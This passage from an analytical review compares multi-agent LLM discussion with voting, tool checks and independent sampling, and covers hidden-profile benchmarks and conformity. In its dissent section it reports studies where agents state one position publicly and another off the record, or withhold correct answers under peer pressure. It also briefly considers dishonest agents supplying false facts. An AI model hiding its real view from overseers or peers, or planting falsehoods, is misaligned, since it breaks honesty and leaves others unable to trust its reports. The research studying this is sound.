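Two smaller experiments come closer to measuring the effect of the exchange itself. On FEVER, accuracy was lowest when the system stopped after the first round, in which the agents search and answer independently. It rose until the third round and dipped slightly at the fourth. But each extra round adds searches as well as arguments, and the extra searching alone might have produced the same gain.

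In the other experiment, agents had to search with the original claim every time instead of rewriting their queries. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1.0 on AVERITEC, and stayed the same on FAVIQ, a total loss of about 11 claims out of 800. One of these may have resembled the claim about Mel Ott, a baseball player, for which the first queries found only his statistics for single seasons. A later query for his career total of runs batted in returned the figure, 1,860. Discussion could plausibly help by leading agents to better queries like this, though an agent working alone could also notice that its first search hadn't found the right evidence.

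Tool-MAD's 3-point lead over MADKE with GPT-4o-mini is uncertain because the margin of error on each set of 200 claims is about 6 points either way. On the medical sets, Tool-MAD scored 77.0% against MADKE's 74.0% on MedQA, and 29.0% against 21.5% on PubMedQA. Both PubMedQA scores are below the 33% expected from guessing among yes, no and maybe, so it is hard to learn anything from them.

A good search can also be marked wrong when the answer key is out of date. The web agent refuted one of the claims, about the police chief of Fort Myers, by finding that the chief had recently died. The older answer key still listed the claim as true.

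### Studies that fill more of the cells

In *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning*, Trirat, Kwak and colleagues (2026) posed questions about time series, such as share prices and temperature records, to GPT-4.1-mini. They ran the model as a single step-by-step reasoner and in an ordinary discussion, with charts available to both. They tested each method with and without the same two tools, one for looking up values in the series and one for running code, which allows a rough four-way comparison.

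| Questions | Tools | One agent | Discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | no | 42.5% | 38.1% | −4.4 |
| Classification | yes | 33% | 39% | +6 |
| Question answering | no | 71.6% | 64.7% | −6.9 |
| Question answering | yes | 63% | 67% | +4 |

Only the differences within a row are comparable, because the rows with tools come from a smaller sample of questions. The drop from 42.5% to 33% therefore does not mean that tools did harm. Within rows, discussion lowered accuracy when agents could only argue about the data and raised it when they could look values up, which is consistent with the checkability claim.

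This is the best evidence of its kind here, but it is still thin. The sample with tools had 20 questions for each task, so 4 points on question answering is only a few questions. Discussion also used about 82,000 tokens per question, compared with 31,000 for the single agent. Nobody tested a vote among two or three independent agents with tools, which would have used about as many tokens as the discussion.

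Trirat and colleagues' own method, TS-Debate, did better than ordinary discussion with the same tools, scoring 47% on classification and 83% on question answering while using slightly fewer tokens. One analyst studies the text, another the charts and a third the numbers, and then they read one another's reports. Three reviewers check individual claims by lookup or code and mark them as verified, unverified or contradicted, and a final agent weighs the reviews. The improvement could come from this checking, from giving the analysts different views of the data, or from an early step that prompts for background knowledge.

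The reviewers' verdicts give reason to doubt the checking. Of 28,741 verdicts, 94.5% were "verified" and only 1.6% "contradicted", yet TS-Debate got nearly half of the classification questions wrong. Either the reviewers were lenient, or the claims they checked were true but did not determine the answer. For example, an analyst can correctly report that a series peaks in March and still misclassify it.

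TS-Debate was significantly worse than the best alternative on two tasks, predicting weather values and filling in missing values. In both, the correct value is absent from the data, so a lookup can't test the answer. This fits the checkability claim, but TS-Debate had the lowest average error on the financial regression tasks, which also include forecasts of values absent from the data.

Other studies remove one component of a system at a time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) tested a system that writes research proposals, on a scale where the full system scores 50 by construction. The average score was 49.5 without retrieval and 33.0 without discussion. Discussion seems to matter far more than retrieved evidence here, but the version without discussion also used much less computation, because it wrote, reviewed and revised its proposal in a single response. The scores also measure how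 good a proposal seems, which discussion can improve more easily than it can improve the accuracy of the claims.

In *Materealize* (2026), agents with chemistry tools plan how to make a material. Their score rose from 0.440 with one round of discussion to 0.469 with three and 0.496 with four. The tools stayed the same, so they alone cannot explain the rise, but the longer discussions also used more computation, which could explain some of it.

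| Study | No tools, no discussion | No tools, discussion | Tools, no discussion | Tools, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | one agent | yes | one agent, one source | yes |
| Trirat and colleagues | one agent | yes | one agent | yes |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | | yes | one response | yes |
| *Materealize* | | | | yes, by length |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | vote of nine | yes | | |
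| Huang and Caragea | vote of ten | yes | | |

In the two studies that compared discussion with a proper vote, the agents had no tools and discussion had almost no lead. Discussion had clear leads in the studies with tools, but none of those included a proper vote. Tools may make discussion useful, or the leads may come from comparing discussion with weaker methods.

### Independent samples and the same check

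The strongest alternative to a discussion with tools is to draw many independent answers, run the check on each, and keep the first that passes, which is simpler than voting. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right and the check makes no errors, this method fails with ten samples only when all ten are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Real checks let some wrong answers through. If a share f of wrong answers pass, and each of n samples is right with probability p, then

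accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p) × f) × (1 − ((1 − p) × (1 − f))ⁿ)

The first factor is the chance that a passing answer is right, and the second is the chance that any answer passes.

| Wrong answers that pass | Ten samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
| 5% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 55% | 56% |

With a perfect check, accuracy approaches 100% as more answers are sampled, even if individual answers are often wrong, so discussion can add little. If the check passes 20% of wrong answers, sampling more than ten answers barely improves accuracy. Further gains require better answers, a better check, or a way to choose among the answers that pass, such as a vote.

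Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared independent sampling with tool-using agents on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The first method sampled complete programs independently until the site's judge accepted one. The second used a single agent that could write, run and debug code in a terminal. The third split the same budget among three such agents. They capped each problem at $2 or, in a separate comparison, at 50 model calls. Independent sampling solved more problems than either agent method at any given cost, on both easy and hard problems. It also solved more for a given number of model calls.

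The agents in this experiment didn't talk to one another, so it bears on discussion only indirectly. It shows that being able to run code and respond to the result may help less than a fresh attempt. When Dong and Shigida had GPT-4.1 sort the agents' failures, some agents had cycled through small changes to the same wrong idea, and others had spent their effort debugging side issues. Sampling also had the advantage of a nearly ideal check, since the contest judge could be used after every attempt. A programmer with a few home-made tests would be closer to the bottom row of the table.

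The paper also gives a rule for spending a fixed budget. If each attempt with a method uses c units of the budget and succeeds with probability p, the rule is to pick the method with the highest −ln(1 − p) / c and repeat it until it succeeds. For example, if a single sample takes one call and succeeds 20% of the time, a six-call discussion is worth using only if it succeeds at least 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74% of the time.

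The rule applies to one problem at a time and assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. An average success rate of 20% can come from problems of very different difficulty. If samples are right 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the rest, ten samples and a perfect check solve just under 50% of all the problems, far below the 89% in the table. More samples would not help with the other half. A discussion that sometimes solved those problems would beat sampling on them, even if it were slow and used a lot of compute.

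### What discussion can add to a check

Agents could choose together what to test. In the example of the largest number, one agent needs to suggest a list of negative numbers. If better tests cut the share of wrong answers that pass from 20% to 5%, the accuracy of ten samples rises from 55% to 78%. Raising each sample's chance of being right from 20% to 40% would help about as much. Tool-MAD rewrites queries in a similar attempt to get better evidence, and the small benefit suggests that agents may improve real tests only modestly.

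Results can also be inconclusive. If a program fails one test out of twenty, the program or the test may be wrong. If a search finds nothing, the claim may be false or the query may be poor. A second agent could work out the expected output independently or try another query. Tool-MAD relies partly on the faithfulness score to handle conflicts between its agents, but that score measures whether an answer follows from its documents, so an agent that accurately reports a false document gets a high score. Comparing the documents' sources and dates would give the agents more evidence for deciding which answer to trust.

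Discussion is most clearly useful for repairing solutions when a check has rejected every candidate, because a judge that chooses among them cannot produce a right one. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) compared discussion with a judge as ways to combine the work of two teams of agents that turn written problems into optimisation models. The judge could only select one team's solution, whereas teams that discussed their solutions sometimes reached a correct one that neither had at first. However, fresh samples can also produce new solutions, so a judge limited to two candidates is a weak baseline.

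*An Exact Generate* (2026) used a better control. Thirty agents wrote programs for HumanEval+, a set of coding tasks, then revised them either alone or after reading the other 29 agents' work. One exchange raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.1%, and a second added nothing. Reading peers' work beat revising alone by 2.4 points and was better for all five models, but on hard knowledge questions, revising alone was better. Discussion seems to suit coding tasks. However, the exchange took 60 calls and did only about as well as a sparser arrangement of the agents that took 30.

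### One agent that looks for its own errors

Discussion is supposed to help by exposing an answer to objections, and a single agent can also raise objections to its own work. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, BlackSwan, for agents that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending payments. The name refers to Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it.

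Before any action that would change something, the agent states what the action should achieve and lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to some part of the code it is about to run. It then tests each suspicion using only actions that change nothing, such as reading messages. If it confirms even one, it withholds the action and drafts another. Suspicions that it cannot settle without acting do not block the action.

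Suppose a user asks an agent to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, and both will support the payment it plans. If the agent suspected that someone on the list did not come, it would check the messages and find that one guest had cancelled.

BlackSwan with Qwen3.5-27B completed 84.7% of the harder test tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, compared with 58.4% for the same agent without checks. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold, completed 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' version and 69.8% in the original report. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

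Oh and colleagues also ran a four-way comparison of a kind that research on discussion lacks. They varied whether the agent looked for ways the action could be wrong or for conditions the action needed, and whether the agent wrote these down before testing or formed them as it went.

| The agent looks for | Written down before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
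| Conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped by 5.6 points when the agent had committed to a list and by 0.1 when it had not. An agent that chooses its objections while gathering evidence can drift towards ones it expects to dismiss. The same could happen in a discussion where agents agree on what to check only after they have begun to agree on the answer. (When a group should run its checks is a question for the section on dissent.)

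On three of the four models that Oh and colleagues tried, the method completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as acting without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. They did not compare it with repeated attempts at equal cost. Repeated attempts are a poor alternative when actions are hard to undo, because an agent that sends several payments cannot keep the correct one and cancel the rest.

BlackSwan shows that useful objections do not require a second agent, at least when the agent can test them. The most common remaining error, at 16.1 per 100 tasks, was a required change that the agent never made. A procedure that examines proposed actions is poorly suited to catching such omissions. A second agent that worked out the task independently might still catch them, but Oh and colleagues did not try one.

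## Agents that hold different information

Voting, judging and testing are all ways to choose among answers that agents produced separately, so they fail if no agent can reach the right answer from what it knows. Suppose one agent knows that a shipment left on Monday and another knows that the route takes three days. Neither can work out the arrival day alone, no matter how many times it tries, but either can after a single message from the other.

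*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit in a general form. When n agents answer independently, the probability that at least one answer is right is called *pass@n*. No rule that picks one of their answers can be right more often than this. Pass@n is at most n times the accuracy of one agent, so if each agent is right 3% of the time, at least one of ten agents is right at most 30% of the time. Accuracy after an exchange can exceed pass@n because the agents can produce answers that none of them gave at first.

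Suppose that agents hold different information and that, out of 100 questions, the vote before discussion is right on 5, only an outvoted agent is right on 15, and no agent is right on 80. If discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, finds the right answer to 30% of the questions every agent missed, and overturns 10% of the correct votes, the earlier equation, gain = H × R + N × I − V × L, gives 6 + 24 − 0.5 = 29.5 more correct answers. Most of the gain comes from questions every agent had missed, and little is lost because the vote was rarely right to begin with. When Zhao and colleagues' agents all saw the same question, they found answers that every agent had missed only 7% to 10% of the time.

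Agents can differ in other ways without holding different information:

| How the agents differ | What one agent may lack | Can more separate answers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in one model | A careful or lucky attempt | Yes, from the same model |
| Personas, such as "lawyer" or "sceptic" | An angle on the same facts | Yes, with the other instruction |
| Different models | Knowledge or skill from training | Usually, from the other model |
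| Different private facts | Facts in another agent's context | No |

Jeong and colleagues' fact-checkers are a mild case of the last kind. They gained about 8 points from searching two different sources, but the study did not test a single agent that searched both.

### The hidden profile

The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) studied an extreme version of this problem, the *hidden profile*, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one. Human groups often miss the right option. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), found that groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and reached the right answer less often than groups whose members all had full information.

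Shared facts come up more often in discussion partly because more people can mention them. If each of four people independently mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4, a fact they all know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, and a fact only one of them knows comes up with probability 0.4. Repetition can then make the shared facts seem more important.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the hidden profile for language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four leaders of a village must choose where to evacuate. They all know that:

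- a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies
- a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers
- a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy
- a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill

North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also has one private fact:

| Agent | Private fact | What it suggests alone |
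|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still usable |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | The river will rise, from an unknown level |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Supplies are on their way |
| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck | There is a fire, in an unknown place |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. The last two mean that the fire is probably at the tunnel, which rules out East Town. North Hill remains, because the mudslide covers the trails and leaves the driveway open. Sharing only some of the facts isn't enough, because if only agents 1 and 2 speak up, the group will probably avoid the bridge and choose the tunnel.

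Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat by text. The share of people who chose correctly rose from 12.5% before the chat to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. For GPT-4.1 agents, the share rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with every fact. Discussion closed about half of the gap between partial and full information for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

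### What HiddenBench found

Li and colleagues wrote three of the benchmark's 65 tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and generated the other 57 with GPT-4.1. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when given every fact and at most 20% of the time when given only their own facts. This selection partly creates the gap between those two conditions, but it did not use results from after the agents' discussion.

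Across 15 models, agents that held different facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with every fact were right 80.7% of the time. Before discussion, accuracy ranged from 8.2% to 21.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when one agent had every fact. GPT-5 Nano did not improve. A model's accuracy with every fact poorly predicted its accuracy after discussion.

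Changing the length or tone of the conversation did not solve the problem. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty, although three tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the fall. Asking the agents to cooperate left accuracy at 20% to 24%. Telling them that they might hold different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Instructing one of the four agents to take an adversarial stance raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

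Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents tended to do worse. Discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and only 0.6 in groups of seven. This comparison is rough because the groups had different tasks, with just five tasks for each size above four. Still, one would expect a decline if every agent holds a necessary fact. If each fact has a 0.8 probability of being mentioned, independently of the others, a group of three will mention all its facts 51% of the time and a group of seven 21% of the time.

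Li and colleagues tested whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them by attaching everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Adding a "secretary" that summarised what agents had already said raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, because a summary cannot include facts that no agent has mentioned.

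A short protocol achieved most of the same gain without forcing agents to disclose everything. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents gave both facts and objections, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

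The starting scores in these experiments are oddly low. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 benchmark tasks with four agents but 3.7% on these 18, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark but 17.3% here. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, so they seem unlikely to have been that much harder by chance. The discussion or the scoring may have differed. Measured from 32.1%, the protocol's gain for GPT-4.1 would be about 48 points instead of 76, still far larger than any gain from discussion among agents with the same facts.

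### Pooling facts and discussing them

Discussion on HiddenBench usually beats separate answers but loses to one agent that has all the facts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) calls the independent vote the natural comparison for hidden profiles, because asking one agent repeatedly can't reveal the study's clues held privately by other agents. Comparing discussion with that vote shows whether the exchange supplied missing facts. Anyone who could put every fact into one prompt should compare discussion with a single agent given that prompt.

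Discussion is therefore useful when agents cannot simply pool their facts. The material may be too long for one agent to read, or confidentiality rules may prevent agents from sharing whole documents. Agents may also gather facts in different places while they work, without knowing which ones the others need.

Even when agents hold different information, a plan for who reads what may help more than open conversation. He et al. built a task called DocSweep, in which the answer is spread over more documents than one agent can read in full. Four agents that organised themselves scored 20.0%, partly because they opened some of the same documents. When three agents split the documents and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 93.0%.

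### Newer models

The 15 models first tested on HiddenBench are now old, but He and colleagues ran its tasks on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 open model from Alibaba. They compared several ways for four agents to communicate and expressed each method's token use as the number of independent agents that would use as many tokens.

| What the agents exchanged | Accuracy | Cost in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
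| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 8.6 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, told that facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 |
| All facts, with comments | 88.1% | 7.9 |
| Private facts only, copied word for word | 95.9% | 6.2 |
| All facts with comments, plus copied private facts | 97.2% | 6.0 |

All six methods beat a vote among independent agents with the same total budget. A single agent given every fact and an equal budget scored 94.2%, so copying private facts did about as well as pooling them in advance. The 1.7-point difference is about one task out of 65.

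Two-round discussion scored about the same as pass@n at the same budget (70.3%). This comparison makes the independent agents look better informed than they were. Each task has three options, so six random guesses would include the right one 91% of the time, but pass@n for about six agents was only 64.9%. The shared facts were leading the agents to the wrong option.

According to He and colleagues, ordinary discussion did worse because agents sent conclusions based on partial facts, and other agents adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they lacked. In one case, an argument misled an agent that already had every fact. In the evacuation task, a conclusion such as "West City looks safest" would be much less useful than a fact such as "the river is just below the bridge". But comments cannot always be harmful, since the most accurate method included them.

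The same study found that discussion helped a great deal when agents held different facts, but little or not at all when they held the same ones. When agents running a smaller Qwen model had identical information, discussion did not beat a vote that used the same amount of compute on any of six sets of questions. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents, also with identical information, discussed GPQA questions and did not reliably beat even a single agent.

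Agents can sometimes organise the pooling of information themselves, but they use many tokens to do so. In another experiment, each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of the discussions, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, but the group used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, mostly for negotiating and waiting. When one agent was given all the allowances in advance, accuracy reached 86.3% with roughly half as many tokens. Of the six models that He and colleagues tried, only Qwen3.8-27B often gathered the allowances in one agent.

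### Contracts, tax rules and medical papers

HiddenBench supplies short, preselected facts. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built more realistic tasks from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each task, they looked for a set of facts that supports the right decision only if none is missing. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three conditions.

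The success rate was highest when one agent's prompt contained all the necessary facts. Splitting the same facts among several agents lowered it by 22.9 percentage points on average. Giving those agents the source documents instead, so that they also had to find the facts, lowered it by another 19.9 points. A group can therefore fail before discussion starts, because an agent does not recognise which part of its own material matters.

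The first loss depends partly on how the agents communicate. It comes from a setup in which a coordinator chose each speaker and asked it a question. Letting agents speak in a fixed order instead raised success by 17.8 points on financial tasks with two Qwen3 models. The coordinator's questions could be too narrow to draw out everything an agent held. On two sets of legal tasks, increasing GPT-5.5's message limit from 32 to 128 tokens also raised success, from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

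Park and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps after agents have shared their facts. They kept the facts in each transcript the same and added correct inferences that agents had drawn by combining facts. This raised success by 14.6 and 17.7 points when the participating Qwen3 model also made the final decision, but by only 5.7 and 8.2 points when GPT-5.5 made it. A stronger decision maker could combine more of the facts itself. With GPT-5.5 deciding, the best arrangement was for all agents to report at once without reading each other's reports. A group with a strong final decision maker may therefore need agents to report what they know more than it needs them to discuss it.

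### Deciding who speaks next

When the facts have to come out through conversation, someone can direct it. Consilience, the method from Babu and colleagues, does this without answering the question itself:

1. After each message, every agent gives a probability for each option.
2. The system estimates how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added a new fact, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence.
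3. A controller chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply new evidence, or let a quiet agent share its facts.
4. For a challenge or an explanation, the agent that disagrees most speaks next. For the other two requests, the agent that has spoken least does.

On HiddenBench, the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83% accuracy over 12 models, compared with about 26% for taking turns in a fixed order. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, the controller scored 100% and taking turns scored 43.1%. Removing the request to a quiet agent caused the largest average drop in accuracy, which fits the idea that the main obstacle is getting agents to share their private facts.

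The rule-based controller also beat agents that had every fact but did not discuss them, on 11 of the 12 models and by 13 points on average. Small models accounted for much of that lead, which was generally smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.7% with every fact and 64.4% with Consilience, which suggests that a weak model may handle facts better a few at a time. Consilience also used far more computation than the agents that had every fact, because before each message it tries out the possible requests on copies of the discussion, and every agent updates its beliefs in each copy.

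The two sets of scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks. Each Consilience score matches a whole number of tasks out of 45, while the comparison scores match whole numbers out of all 65. This difference could account for leads of a few points but could hardly explain a gain of 57 points over fixed turns. One agent with all the facts does not always do better than a discussion. On a separate set of generated travel-planning tasks, it scored 36.6%, while even discussion in fixed turns scored 49.8%.

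Babu and colleagues also guarantee that, with a chosen probability, the controller's request will score within a set margin of the best request available at that step. The system's own score covers uncertainty, disagreement, new evidence and length, so the guarantee does not give the probability that the group's answer is right. A series of requests that each score well may still miss a necessary fact.

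### Knowledge that agents bring with them

People and models can also hold different information in memory while looking at the same question. Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) studied this with medical questions in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*. They asked whether one partner tends to be right when the other is unsure, a pattern they call *knowledge-certainty diversity*. Disagreement alone is less useful because the partners can't tell from it whose answer to keep.

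They measured how much a group could gain by choosing between its initial answers according to confidence. Suppose the better partner is unsure on 20 of 100 questions. It gets 8 of those right and the other partner gets 13. If the better partner is the more accurate of the two on the remaining 80, deferring on those 20 would gain 5 points. In general, if R is the better partner and P the other, the potential gain is the sum, over R's confidence levels, of

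share of questions at that level × max(0, accuracy of P − accuracy of R)

For groups of three, R is the majority, P is the lone dissenter, and the levels are the dissenter's.

| Group | Answer measured | Before | After | Potential gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | Better model's | 80.3% | 77.7% | 0.0 |
| Three AI models | Majority's | 78.0% | 78.5% | 0.0 |
| Three medical students | Majority's | 78.6% | 85.5% | 2.9 |
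| Student and AI model | Better partner's | 76.8% | 82.7% | 8.0 |

The models in the first two rows were Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from three different companies. The weaker model in a pair was no more accurate than the stronger one, however confident the stronger one was. Different models therefore don't always have usefully different knowledge. Among students, by contrast, a lone dissenter with the highest confidence was right on 20 of 28 questions. Students who answered again without discussion barely improved, so a second attempt does not explain the student groups' gain.

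These comparisons don't isolate the effect of including people. The human trios had two options per question, while the AI groups had four to ten. The mixed pairs used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, and students chose which questions to discuss. Across 56 individual groups, the measure of potential gain reduced the squared error in predicting the actual gain by 9%. The measure also doesn't count answers that neither partner had at first. The human trios gained 6.9 points, although choosing by confidence could have given them only 2.9.

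### When a private fact is false

The private facts in HiddenBench are all true. In He and colleagues' experiment with copied facts, the software also checked each forwarded line against the official list and rejected any that didn't match. Real groups rarely have such a list. The method's 95.9% accuracy therefore shows how well agents use reliable facts, but is little evidence of how they would handle a mistaken or dishonest member.

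Suppose agent 2 in the evacuation task is wrong that the dam is about to release water. The others can check the inference that a rising river would flood the bridge, but they can't check what agent 2 said about the dam, so only the inference is a *checkable claim*. They would reason correctly from false information and rule out West City.

Pooling private facts is more vulnerable to one agent's mistake than voting is, because the other agents can't outvote a false fact that only one agent claims to know. If a decision needs four private facts, and each is independently true with probability 0.9, all four are true only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

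Overlap between the agents' information helps them catch errors. If two agents learn the same yes-or-no fact from independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong only 1% of the time. In 18% of cases they disagree, so they know to look further. Khan and colleagues' agents resisted planted falsehoods better when they saw all the conflicting facts. In a pure hidden profile, however, each fact has only one source, so no conflict can reveal an error.

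An agent can also harm a group's performance when none of its documents are false. On a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave background material to agents that held none of the necessary facts. Success fell from 69.7% to 22.5%, even though the agents with the necessary facts received the same information as before. When the researchers deleted the uninformed agents' messages and asked for the final decision again, success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. That remedy required knowing which agents had useful information, which a real group would have to work out.

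Mistakes can also spread when later speakers build on them. In Park and colleagues' tests, removing sentences that relied on an earlier error raised success by 1.3 to 7.6 points. Adding correct combinations of facts raised it more. The errors in those tests were the agents' own misstatements, though, and a falsehood planted in a necessary fact could do more damage.

An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for evidence. In one of Sheffer and colleagues' conversations, a student with the right answer gave it up for a confident model's wrong one and became more confident. Distrusting every unsupported report would not work either, because the village needs the dam warning. *BASIS* (2026) notes that disagreement on HiddenBench can come from different information or interpretations and does not by itself imply deception. It would be better to look for evidence that another agent can observe.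 Agent 2 could forward the original warning, and agent 1, who knows the river's level, could report whether it starts to rise.

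## Dissent that is voiced and kept

Suppose one agent gets the right answer to the sum from the first section, 54, while three others get 306. The three could check the correct working if they saw it. But if the agents speak in turn, the lone agent may hear 306 three times and then say 306 itself, so the others never see its working. Tools and private facts don't help either if the agent that ran the decisive test, or that knows about the dam, endorses the majority's answer and keeps its evidence to itself. In the gain equation, the recovery rate R then falls to zero, however much headroom there is.

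If the agents answer independently before they talk, everyone sees the right answer at least once. Agents then have to keep supporting it during the discussion, and one supporter is often not enough. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents four peers' answers to multiple-choice questions and controlled how many were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. So if two of the four peers are right and one of those two gives in to the majority, an agent that reads their answers becomes much less likely to answer correctly.

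### Public and private answers

Researchers test whether an agent is withholding dissent by asking for its answer twice, once in front of its peers and once in private with a promise that no other agent will see the reply. Comparing the two answers shows whether having an audience changes what the agent says, but the private answer isn't necessarily what the model believes.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents professional roles and a decision to discuss, such as a promotion or a manuscript submission. In the basic setup, one agent's public and off-the-record positions differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt made open disagreement costly for that agent, they differed about 40% of the time. That rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

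In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 16 of the 20 agents in each group were told to oppose a social norm privately and to want to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of them made neutral or supportive statements in public. Without the instruction to fit in and the hints that everyone else agreed, the range was still 52% to 92%. When one agent then objected openly, it set off a large rise in opposition in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models.

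Neither study used questions with right answers, so they don't show how often agents hide correct ones. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used facts that take two steps to recall, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After an agent answered, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. Agents that had first answered correctly gave in on 8% to 90% of questions, depending on which of four open models they ran. When Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activity as the agents answered, they often found traces of the unspoken first step (Spain, in the example) in agents that gave in, although these were very faint in Llama-3.1-8B. The traces don't show that the agents still believed their first answer, since a model may work out the country from the question whatever it goes on to say. A vote based on such traces was no more accurate than a vote on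 stated answers in the first round of free discussion.

In the same study, Ni and Zou found that hiding an agent's earlier answer from it can greatly change how often it gives in. With the answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, and Qwen3.6-27B on 73% instead of 39%. Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often, on 71% instead of 90%. Showing agents their previous answers may therefore help preserve dissent, but not with every model.

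### How much withholding a correct minority can survive

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a few correct agents can win over a group that is mostly wrong. In their model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and peers see only the public one. When most visible answers oppose an agent's private answer, the agent has two possible responses:

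- With probability c, it withholds its answer and states the majority's. With probability a, it then adopts the majority's answer privately as well.
- Otherwise, it states its own answer and may reconsider because of the disagreement it sees.

Agents in the majority may also reconsider when they see dissent, and they do so more often the more dissent they see.

Suppose that 100 agents in a very large group privately have the right answer and nearly everyone else is wrong. If c is 0.4 and a is 0.5, then 40 of the 100 withhold their answer, and 20 of those 40 adopt the wrong one.

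The other 60 state the right answer. Suppose an agent facing total disagreement always reconsiders, and reconsidering leads to the right answer 80% of the time. Then 12 of the 60 abandon the right answer. But the 60 statements also make wrong agents reconsider. Each statement is a small part of what any one peer sees, but several peers see it, so it prompts one reconsideration on average. The 60 statements therefore lead 60 × 0.8 = 48 wrong agents to the right answer. The net gain is 48 − 12 = 36, or 0.6 for each agent that spoke. This 0.6 is γ (gamma), the net rate of correction after seeing dissent.

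The correct minority has gone from 100 to 100 − 20 + 36 = 116. If c were 0.7 instead, 70 agents would withhold and 35 of them would adopt the wrong answer, while the 30 that spoke would bring a net gain of only 18. The minority would shrink to 83. (Peers respond one round after a statement, which slows these changes but doesn't affect whether the minority grows or shrinks.)

In general, the minority loses c × a of its members through withholding and gains (1 − c) × γ through speaking. It grows if

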